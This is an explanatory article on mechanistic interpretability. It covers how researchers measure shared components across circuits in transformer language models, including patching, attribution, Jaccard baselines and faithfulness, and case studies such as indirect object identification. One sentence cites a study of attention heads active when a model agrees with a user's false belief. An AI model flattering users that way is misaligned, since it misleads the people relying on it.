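# Hub components shared across circuits in transformer language models

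## Circuits, components and the idea of a connective core

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Training sets the model's numerical weights. Nobody designs the procedures those weights carry out, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct them afterwards. They usually look for a circuit, which is a small set of the model's internal parts, with the connections between them, that produces the model's behaviour on one narrow task, such as adding two numbers or completing a sentence with the right name.

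Comparing circuits for different tasks can show whether a model uses separate components for each task or reuses the same few. If every task has its own components, a circuit for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the whole model, as Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. If the same few components recur across circuits, they might form a hub through which the rest of the network exchanges information, which neuroscientists call a connective core when describing the brain. They might also just perform routine operations that many tasks need. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some terms from both neuroscience and interpretability research.

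### The transformer as a graph

A transformer first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers (2,304 of them in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at a single token position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability for that token.

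Heads and MLP blocks, together called components, each compute something from the vectors and add the result back in, rather than overwriting them. If x stands for the vectors entering a layer with twelve heads, the vectors after attention are x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x), and the MLP block then adds its own term. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself.

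Because the sum keeps every earlier contribution, a component in layer 3 can directly affect one in layer 20. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block, which makes 234 nodes. Any two nodes can be connected unless they are heads in the same layer, which work in parallel, so there are 26,533 possible edges.

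Many of these edges may carry almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues show how to calculate an edge's strength by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer with the input weights of the later one. A single head works in a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate parts and never interact. Since every component can by construction connect to everything downstream, a hub can only be identified by how strong its connections are or how they are used on real inputs.

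### Finding a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers and 144 heads, using unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the natural next word is "Mary". They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

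Activation patching is the standard way to find which components are responsible. The experimenter first runs the model on an altered sentence, such as one in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer becomes John, and saves each component's output to the stream. The experimenter then runs the model on the original sentence once per component, each time replacing that component's output with the saved one. If the logit difference falls sharply, the answer depends on information that the component carries and that differs between the two sentences.

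The swap can also go the other way, from the original sentence into the altered one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that inserting altered activations into the original run tests whether a part is necessary, while inserting original activations into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose two heads can each supply the name alone. Corrupting either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues found similar backup heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the name into the output only after the heads that normally do so are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensates for about 70% of the loss, which can make an important head look less than a third as important as it is.

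Ablation is a blunter method, in which the experimenter replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs and observes what breaks. Wang and colleagues preferred averages because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average as a constant. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

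The choice between patching and ablation matters a good deal when studying shared parts. Patching detects only parts that respond to the difference between two sentences, so it misses a head that does the same grammatical work in both, however much the model depends on it. Ablation detects any part the model relies on, for whatever reason. General-purpose parts are therefore easy to miss with patching and easy to mistake for parts of the mechanism that picks the name with ablation.

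Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they can knock out everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Removing parts one at a time can't replace this test. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well when they knocked out any single MLP block except the first, but could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the later blocks together.

Patching requires a separate run for each component, which takes a lot of compute over thousands of examples. Many recent studies use attribution methods instead. These estimate the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in a component's output by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in that output. Attribution methods score all components at once, and the researcher keeps the top few per cent as the circuit.

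### Components, neurons and features

Components are the coarsest units in common use. An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons, each contributing a single number, and a circuit can also be a set of neurons. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components and 239,616 MLP neurons, with 9,216 neurons in each block. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified both component circuits and neuron circuits in five models with up to 4 billion parameters and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit made of the top 10% of components contains about 23 components, while one made of the top 10% of neurons contains nearly 24,000 neurons.

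One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers prefer to study features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a language or a type of object. Researchers find features by training a second, smaller network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The architecture fixes the number of components and neurons, but the number of features depends on the dictionary size researchers choose, so a count of shared features partly depends on that choice too.

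The unit of analysis affects how much sharing a study can find. Two tasks may use different neurons within one MLP block and share no computation, yet in a graph of components they share a node. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so this is bound to happen often. Li and Subramani similarly point out that tasks relying on different features in the same head or block will inevitably share that component. Comparing neurons can lead to the opposite error. A mechanism that two tasks share could spread over slightly different neurons from one input to the next, and the comparison would then show almost no overlap.

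### Shanahan's connective core

The idea of a connective core comes from global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. In this theory, the brain's many specialised processes for vision, memory, language and so on work unconsciously and in parallel. Their contents compete for access to a limited workspace, and the winner is broadcast to all the other processes. Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, define the workspace as "a functional hub of binding and propagation". Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist then at Imperial College London, wanted to explain how brains implement this workspace in a way that would hold for birds as well as mammals. He recalls in *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity* that he looked for the explanation in the pattern of connections. If the theory was right, there should be hub regions that receive information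 from all over the brain and send it back out widely.

Shanahan's 2012 paper *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* starts with a crow called Betty, who bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to fetch food from a tube. Betty seems to have combined her experience of bending things with her experience of using tools, which she had not connected before. In Shanahan's terms, a new coalition of specialised processes had formed. Linking every process directly to every other would take a prohibitive number of connections, so he proposes that brains use a connective core, a small set of hub regions central to the whole network and richly connected to each other. The core has three roles. It broadcasts information, so that the sight of the wire, for example, can activate every relevant process. It couples processes that have no direct link. It also makes coalitions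 compete, because its capacity is limited, and the winning coalition excludes the others until it breaks up and another takes its place.

Anatomical studies give the proposal some support. They have found a pronounced core of central hubs in human, macaque and cat brains, and Shanahan and his collaborators reported one in the pigeon in 2013. A region needs more than many connections to belong to such a core. Shanahan distinguishes connector hubs, which link different modules of a network, from provincial hubs, which link regions within one module. *Knotty-Centrality* (Shanahan and Wildie, 2012) introduces a measure that scores a set of nodes higher when they are densely connected to each other and lie on many of the shortest paths between other nodes. In the power grid of the western United States, which has 4,941 nodes, the measure picked out four nodes with between four and seven connections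 each, although the best-connected node had 19. None of the four was among the 26 highly connected nodes that a more usual measure identified.

The analogy with transformers is loose in at least two places. First, a brain region needs a physical connection to influence another directly, and the core exists to reduce the need for such connections. In a transformer, the residual stream already joins every component to every later one, so this problem hardly arises. The stream is not a core itself, because it only adds vectors together. Second, information within one pass runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so a component near the input can send information to many others but receive it from few. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), including Shanahan, regard this one-way design as a real difference from brains. They nevertheless accept that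 it does not by itself rule out broadcast or competition, based on the J-space, a workspace-like set of patterns that Anthropic's researchers reported in the model Claude in 2026.

### Four questions about a shared part

Whether a transformer has a core in roughly Shanahan's sense breaks down into four questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

1. Recurrence across tasks. Coalitions change from one situation to another while the core stays, so the same parts should turn up in the circuits of many tasks, including tasks with nothing obvious in common.
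2. Need across tasks. If specialised parts work together through the core, its removal should damage all those tasks, and by more than the removal of random parts of the same kind and number.
3. Breadth of connection. The parts should have strong links to many others, incoming as well as outgoing, and should lie between groups that otherwise have little contact.
4. Integration of specialised parts. What a core part sends on should depend jointly on what several specialised parts have supplied.

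The first two questions are the easiest to test with circuits, but their answers don't show whether a component combines information. A desktop computer's power supply, for example, is in use whether the machine is running a spreadsheet or a game, and unplugging it stops both. It is also wired to most of the other hardware, so it would rank highly on a count of outgoing connections. But it delivers the same voltages whatever the program, and replacing it with another unit of the same rating would leave every calculation unchanged.

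Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a version of this experiment. They simulated the 3,510 transistors of an early processor, removed them one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of another 1,565 stopped none, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Those 385 implement simple functions such as addition, so Jonas and Kording reject the idea that they are specialized for particular games. The 1,560 make up nearly half the chip, which is too many to call a small central core. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small could be similar to these 1,560 transistors. The model cannot complete the sentence about Mary and John without it, but the block could be either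 integrating a great deal of information or doing some routine preparation of the input.

Integration can occur without any of the other three properties. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron in the next layer responds to the two together by raising the logit of "Prize". If either word is corrupted, the circuit no longer produces the answer. The neuron integrates two sources but is far from being a hub. To show that a candidate core integrates its specialised inputs, researchers would need to alter them one at a time and then together, and check that the core's output depends on the combination.

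## How the overlap between two circuits is measured

To compare the circuits for two tasks, a researcher scores every part of the model on each example of a task, keeps the highest-scoring parts as that example's circuit, merges these circuits into one for the task, and compares it with the other task's circuit. The choices made at each step can raise or lower the overlap. The usual estimate of chance overlap is also so low that two circuits can exceed it just because both favour the same type of component.

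### Scoring the parts

Many studies of shared components use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It improves on plain attribution patching. Let x be the original input and x′ the altered one, a(x) a component's output on x, and L a measure of the answer, such as the log-probability of the right token. Plain attribution patching gives the component the score

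[a(x′) − a(x)] · ∂L/∂a, with the gradient taken at x.

The gradient only describes how L behaves very close to the original input. If L has levelled off there, the gradient and the score are both near zero, even if the component matters a lot. Suppose a component's output is a single number, 2 on the original input and 0 on the altered one, and L equals that number up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond it. Swapping in the altered output lowers L from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so plain attribution patching gives a score of 0.

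EAP-IG instead averages the gradient over m points on the way from the altered input to the original:

score = [a(x′) − a(x)] · (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₘ₋₁)/m

Here gₖ is the gradient of L with respect to the component's output when the model's input is z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), where z and z′ are the token vectors of the original and altered text. Li and Subramani use five points. If the output in the example rises linearly with the input, the five points fall at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, where the slopes are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.6, so the score is −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, which is much closer to the true value of −1. To score an edge rather than a component, the researcher multiplies the change in the sender's output by the average gradient at the receiver's input.

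Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the same product but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes the model's output score backwards through the layers and divides it among each layer's inputs, using rules designed to keep the total constant. In practice, RelP is an ordinary backward pass that treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants and replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. In the example, that ratio is 1/2, so the score is −2 × 0.5 = −1. This matches the true effect exactly, but only because the altered output is zero. Li and Subramani apply RelP in the opposite direction, inserting original activations into the altered run. The same example would then give a score of 2, although the true effect is 1.

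RelP needs one backward pass, while EAP-IG needs one for each point. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's estimates with real patching effects on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution patching. This is strong evidence against using plain gradients, but it doesn't show that RelP is better than EAP-IG. The two methods often select different components for the same task.

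### From scores to a task circuit

For each task, Li and Subramani score the model's components on 1,000 examples and keep the top K% for each example. The task circuit consists of every component that appears in at least P% of these per-example circuits. Their main results use K = 10 and P = 50. They also report Reuse@P, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. If an example's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task circuit, its reuse is 0.875. High reuse means the task circuit describes individual examples well.

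K does not determine the size of the task circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's neuron circuit has nearly 24,000 neurons, but few of them recur, and the average task circuit has only 2,242. Any calculation of chance overlap should therefore use the size of the task circuits rather than K.

Keeping a fixed number of top-scoring parts can also create artificial overlap if many parts have equal scores. A rule that always takes the lowest-numbered head first, for example, would fill the last places in both circuits with the same heads. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested this with small transformers they trained to predict the next step of a formal proof. They compared the ten highest-scoring heads of an ordinary model with those of a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was high under a fixed rule for ties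 and fell sharply when they broke ties at random. Groups of connections from the same extracted circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline.

### Jaccard overlap and its chance level

The Jaccard overlap of two circuits A and B is the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two circuits is 0 if they have no parts in common and 1 if they are identical. The parts compared can be nodes or edges, and the two choices can give considerably different results. Two circuits may both contain heads 3, 5 and 8, but if information goes from 3 to 5 in one and from 3 to 8 in the other, they share three nodes and no edges.

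Random circuits also overlap a little. Suppose each circuit holds a fraction p of all the parts, chosen at random. A given part is then in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². Dividing one by the other gives the expected overlap:

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

If two circuits each contain a fraction p of the components, their Jaccard overlap expected by chance is p/(2 − p), which is about 0.053 at p = 10% and 0.013 for the top 2.5% of edges. If they contain different fractions p and q, it is pq/(p + q − pq), which *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proves for random sets in general. The average Gemma 2 2B task circuit contains 2,242 neurons, or 0.94% of the model's neurons, so the chance level is about 0.005. A neuron overlap of 0.03 would be six times that level, but would look negligible if compared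 with the 0.053 for p = 10%.

Jaccard overlap can also mislead when two circuits differ greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani's neuron circuit for their harder set of science questions has about 170 neurons, while their circuit for a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects has nearly 6,900. Even if the larger circuit contained every neuron of the smaller one, the Jaccard overlap would be only 0.025. In such cases it helps to also report the share of each circuit that lies inside the other.

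Researchers can also calculate how likely a given overlap is by chance. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) does this for circuits from a model before and after instruction tuning. The number of parts shared by two random sets of fixed size follows the hypergeometric distribution, so the probability can be calculated exactly. But the calculation assumes that all the model's heads or edges are equally likely to be chosen, and real circuits are rarely spread so evenly.

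### Controls matched for type and layer

A model with four layers, each with nine heads and one MLP block, has 40 components, so the top 10% is four components. Suppose circuit A contains the MLP blocks of layers 1, 2 and 3 and one head, while circuit B contains the MLP blocks of layers 2, 3 and 4 and a different head. They share two of the six components that appear in either circuit, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.33, over six times the chance level of 0.053.

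Yet any two circuits that each contain three of the four MLP blocks must share at least two. Choosing three blocks and one head at random for each circuit gives an expected overlap of about 0.4, so A and B overlap slightly less than chance when the control matches their component types. The apparent similarity came entirely from both circuits consisting mostly of MLP blocks.

Real circuits have the same problem. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found that every circuit they extracted contained every MLP block, and that most of the shared edges involved MLP blocks although the models had far more heads. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits for individual examples have 24 components, typically about 22 of the 26 MLP blocks and two of the 208 heads. Random circuits with this composition would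 share on average 22 × 22/26 = 18.6 blocks and almost no heads, for an overlap of about 0.63, and their overlap could not be below 0.60. An overlap of 0.65 in this model would be about twelve times the usual chance level but barely above the level expected from random circuits with the same composition.

To correct for depth in the same way, researchers divide the components into groups, such as the heads of each layer. If A has a heads in a group of n and B has b, the number they would share by chance is ab/n on average, and the total is the sum over all groups. If two circuits each take 20 of Gemma 2 2B's 208 heads, all from the upper half of the layers, chance overlap is 0.11, about twice what it would be if the heads could come from any layer. Exact matching by layer doesn't work for MLP blocks because each layer has only one, so the control would always pick the same blocks as the circuit.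 Researchers can instead match blocks by broader bands of layers, or test the heads separately.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares the attention heads that matter when a model agrees with a user's false belief with those that matter when it judges false statements, and tests their overlap against random sets of heads matched by layer. Even for unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic, the top heads overlapped four to seven times as much as expected by chance without layer matching. Overlap well above chance is therefore weak evidence that two tasks share a particular mechanism, and an unrelated task is a useful second baseline.

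*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures edge overlap in each layer, to show where in the model the circuits overlap, and compares it with a baseline of randomly drawn edges. But the random edges are drawn evenly from the whole graph, so if both circuits have many edges in the late layers, their overlap there will exceed the baseline for that reason alone.

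### Cross-task faithfulness

Even a well-controlled overlap gives every part equal weight. Two circuits could share 90% of their nodes and differ in the one head that supplies the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* therefore recommends testing whether one task's circuit can do the other task. To test task B's circuit on task A, the experimenter runs the model on an original input from task A, keeps the edges in B's circuit as they are, and replaces the activations on all other edges with those from A's altered input. Nothing from task B enters the run except the list of edges. If M is the model's score on task A, such as the logit difference, then

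faithfulness = (M with B's circuit − M on the altered input) / (M on the original input − M on the altered input)

averaged over examples. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the original sentence about Mary and John and −3.5 on the altered one. If another task's circuit gives 1.75, its faithfulness is 5.25/7 = 0.75, which means that it restores three quarters of the difference.

Faithfulness can also depend on which task's circuit is tested on the other task. If A's circuit contains everything task B needs, but B's circuit lacks a part that task A needs, then A's circuit will do well on B while B's does badly on A. Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference.

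Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared methods for finding circuits and argued that overlap alone is misleading. The circuits found by plain attribution patching and by EAP-IG both overlapped heavily with circuits that earlier researchers had found by direct intervention, but the EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better.

The two measures can also disagree when overlap is low. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) found no marked edge overlap between the circuits for calculating arithmetic expressions and for spelling them out in words, yet the spelling circuit did reasonably well at calculating. They suggest that a few shared edges may account for much of the performance on several tasks, which a plain count of edges would not show.

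A large circuit full of general-purpose parts may work on almost any task, so faithfulness, like overlap, needs a baseline of random circuits with the same size and composition. Kisako and colleagues found that the smallest spelling circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on spelling did worse at calculating than a larger spelling circuit, probably because the larger one included edges that spelling didn't need. They also warn that faithfulness scores can be misleadingly large when the original and altered inputs give nearly the same result, because the denominator is then small.

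### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is sufficient. To find out whether tasks need the same parts, Li and Subramani remove one task's circuit and measure the loss of accuracy on another. Their specificity gap for task A is

(drop on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without each other task's circuit)

in percentage points. If removing A's own circuit costs 60 points and removing the other tasks' circuits costs 58 on average, the gap is 2. The gap would also be near zero if no circuit mattered and every removal cost one point, so it is only informative alongside the drops themselves.

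Removing many components hurts performance whichever ones they are. Li and Subramani therefore also remove a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. If accuracy is 90% with the full model, 75% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5. No matching random set exists when the circuit contains more than half of the model's heads or more than half of its MLP blocks. For example, a circuit with 22 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 MLP blocks leaves only four outside it.

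Researchers also split each pair of circuits, A and B, into three sets: the components in both (the shared core), those only in A, and those only in B. They then remove each set separately. If the two tasks share some mechanisms but also have their own, removing the core should impair both tasks, while removing the A-only components should mainly impair task A. The core is often the largest set, so its removal needs to be compared with the removal of a control set of the same size.

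### How the measures bear on the four questions

Jaccard overlap can show whether components recur across circuits, provided the baseline matches the circuits' size, component types and depth. But high overlap between every pair of circuits does not guarantee that all of them share a core set of components. For example, if three circuits consist of heads 1 and 2, heads 2 and 3, and heads 1 and 3, every pair shares a head, but no head is in all three. To find a core, researchers have to count how many circuits each component belongs to.

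If removing the shared components hurts performance on every task much more than removing a matched random set does, that is evidence that the tasks need those components. A small specificity gap is consistent with shared need but can't establish it. Cross-task faithfulness can't establish it either, because a circuit may be able to support a task that the model could also do without that circuit.

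These measures provide little evidence about how broadly each component is connected. Li and Subramani select nodes and then automatically include the edges between them, so their circuits don't show which connections are strong. Edge overlap shows whether the same connections recur, but not how many strong connections each component has.

None of the measures tests integration, because none of them shows how a part's output depends on its inputs.

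## Two tasks that use mostly the same attention heads

By 2023 researchers had good evidence that language models reuse individual general-purpose heads, such as induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. They did not know whether models also reuse larger structures. Merullo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium by comparing the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John with the circuit for a question about the colours of objects. Most of the important attention heads were the same, even though the two tasks differ in grammar and content.

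### The indirect object circuit

The task with Mary and John is called indirect object identification, because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues found its circuit using a method called path patching. Ordinary patching mixes up direct and indirect effects, because changing one head also changes every later head that depends on it. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence with other names, but passes the change only to a chosen receiver, such as the final logits or one later head. They first found the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then the heads that most affected those, and so on back towards the input.

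The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the example where Mary and John go to the store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", the main steps are as follows.

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two induction heads supply the same information by another route.
2. Inhibition heads act at the last word, "to". About half of their attention goes to the second "John", from which they copy the signal about the repeated name. Their output changes the queries of the mover heads. A query is the vector that determines where a head attends, and the change makes the mover heads attend less to "John".
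3. Mover heads also act at "to". They attend to the names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. With "John" inhibited, 59% of their attention goes to "Mary", so the model answers "Mary".

Wang and colleagues checked that mover heads copy names in general by calculating what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. For the three mover heads, that name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative movers, instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

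A mover head's output depends on both the inhibition heads, which influence where it attends, and the residual stream at the position it attends to, which supplies the name. This is integration in the sense of the fourth question, though the head combines only a few sources.

The 26 heads are only part of the mechanism. With all other heads knocked out, the circuit came within 13% of the full model's logit difference. But Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and found gaps of up to 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently has other ways to find the name, so any count of heads shared with this circuit covers only the part researchers have identified.

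### The Colored Objects circuit

In the second task, Colored Objects, the model must name the colour of one object from a list, such as the pencil when a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. Each prompt starts with a solved example that uses other objects. GPT-2 Small is poor at this task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 384 heads. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time.

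They first repeated the search for the indirect object circuit in this larger model and found the same kinds of heads. One difference was the negative mover, head 19.1 (head 1 of layer 19, counting from zero). In GPT-2 small, the negative movers lower the logit of the right answer. Head 19.1 instead attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model choose the right answer.

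The Colored Objects circuit also starts by detecting a repetition. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads attend to the first "pencil" or the word after it. Three content gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) then attend from the end of the text to the second "pencil" and to the word "color", and their output changes the mover heads' queries. The mover heads attend to the colours and copy one into the answer. The repetition thus directs the mover heads towards the matching colour in this task, whereas in the other task it directs them away from the repeated name.

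To test the content gatherers, Merullo and colleagues stopped them from attending to the words of the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from picking one of the three colours at random. When they did the same to three other heads from the same layers, accuracy stayed at about 50%.

### How Merullo and colleagues counted the overlap

When Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, the two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either, a Jaccard overlap of 78%. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover appeared only in the indirect object circuit, and the three content gatherers appeared only in the Colored Objects circuit.

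Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads out of 384 would overlap by about 4%. If all the heads had to come from the same half of the layers, this would rise to only 8%. The measured overlap includes only attention heads, so MLP blocks that appear in every circuit cannot have inflated it. The exact figure depends on the threshold, which Merullo and colleagues chose as the lowest that captured the components they had identified in both circuits. They say they have no exact way to quantify overlap.

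The count also weights all heads equally, although their importance differs between tasks. Head 15.14 is the most important mover head for Colored Objects, contributing 28% of the logit difference, while head 18.5 matters much more for the indirect object task.

### Changing four heads

The three inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects, but they do not help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. Patching them improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The negative mover puts most of its attention on the first token and usually less than 5% on the colours.

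If these heads work the same way with colours as with names, making them attend to the wrong colours should help the model find the right one. Merullo and colleagues therefore fixed the attention of all four heads from the end of the text, putting half on each of the two wrong colours.

| Heads changed | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
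| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new errors. The gain from the negative mover is not very informative, because that head directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads are more interesting, because in the indirect object circuit they work mainly through the mover heads. After the intervention, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among all the heads not changed directly, those with the largest direct effect on the answer beforehand also tended to gain the most (rank correlation 0.69).

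The indirect object circuit led to a correct prediction about how one group of heads would affect another in a different task. This is stronger evidence than the overlap in heads, because two circuits can contain the same heads and connect them differently.

The experiment has two limits. The experimenters supplied the signal for which colours were wrong, so 93.7% measures what the later heads can do with a correct signal, not what the model could achieve alone. The three inhibition heads are also in the part of the circuit that the tasks do not share. The result shows that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colours too, but the unmodified model does not use it well in this task. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are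 in layers 12 and 13.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, later found a reason a signal about names could work for colours. They replaced the output of one inhibition head in GPT-2 small with vectors along a single line in the residual stream. Moving one way along the line made a mover head avoid the first name, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. The signal therefore encodes a position in the text rather than a particular word. The same kind of signal also affected how well the model recalled an item from a list, and adjusting it often raised accuracy by more than 20%.

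### Numerals, number words and months

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three more closely related tasks in GPT-2 small: continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. They placed the sequences in short texts, with 1,536 texts for each task. In one text, Kyle was born in February, Bob in March and Grant in April, and the model has to give the next month for Madison. Starting from the whole model, they removed components one at a time, as long as the logit difference stayed above 80% of its original value.

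The listed circuits contain 14 heads for numerals, 19 for number words and 13 for months. The Jaccard overlap is 0.65 between numerals and number words, 0.42 between numerals and months, and 0.45 between number words and months, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 expected by chance. Eight heads are in all three circuits, where chance would give fewer than one, so these tasks share a small core of heads.

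Lan and colleagues worked out what some of these heads do. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a sequence. When they shuffled the numerals in a text but left the months in order, it linked the months but not the numerals. Head 9.1 attends to the latest member and raises the logit of the next one. It does this for 87% of numerals, compared with 3% for the average head. Given "August", however, it promotes "eighth" and "ninth" rather than "September". MLP block 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next member. Before that block, the model's top prediction is usually the last member of the sequence, and after it, the next one.

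They also ran each circuit on the other tasks, with the indirect object circuit as a control. The scores are percentages of the full model's logit difference:

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect object | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The indirect object circuit is a good control because it included every MLP block and 26 heads, more than any of the sequence circuits. Its failure shows that a large set of components is not enough without the right heads. The table also shows an asymmetry that Jaccard overlap doesn't capture, since the numerals circuit continues months better than the full model does, while the months circuit reaches only 44% on numerals.

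A head can belong to all three circuits but matter much more to some than to others. Removing head 0.1 from the full model reduced performance by 5% on numerals, 30% on months and 92% on number words.

In Meta's Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, Lan and colleagues found a circuit of roughly 80 to 90 heads for each of three tasks, and 16 heads were in all three circuits. Random circuits of the same sizes would again share fewer than one head on average. Setting all the heads in any one circuit to zero made the model fail on 92% to 100% of the two-digit additions and subtractions they tested, whereas removing 100 random heads made it fail on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. This suggests that arithmetic needs some of the same heads. But all their test prompts involved numbers, dates or ordered lists, so the results cannot show whether the damage was specific to such tasks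 or would have affected any text.

### String operations that can be combined

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations that are related by construction. Given the input A B C D, copy gives A B C D, echo gives A B C D D, repeat gives A B C D A B C D, reverse gives D C B A, swap gives D B C A and shift gives B C D A.

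To find a circuit, they froze the model and trained an on/off switch for each neuron output in the attention and MLP layers. Training rewarded agreement with the full model's output and penalised every switch that stayed on. They replaced switched-off outputs with their averages for that task. The smallest circuit, for copy, kept about 13% of the outputs, and the circuit for repeat kept about 20%.

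Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap between 0.20 and 0.30, two to three times the 0.09 expected for two random circuits the size of those for copy and repeat. Part of the excess probably reflects the type of component, because the copy circuit consists largely of attention outputs that carry information from the input to the output half of the model, and it uses almost nothing else in the output half.

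The reverse, swap and shift circuits had the highest overlaps with each other, between 0.36 and 0.42. But the reverse circuit got only 1% of swap tasks right and none of the shift tasks. So shared neurons don't guarantee that one circuit can do another's task, even when the tasks seem similar.

The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could all perform the copy task, but the copy circuit could not perform theirs. Since the copy circuit also lies largely inside the others, they may include copying as a step. Averages over whole outputs overstate what the copy circuit can do. On swap, its agreement with the full model was 0.64 out of 1 overall, but 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols.

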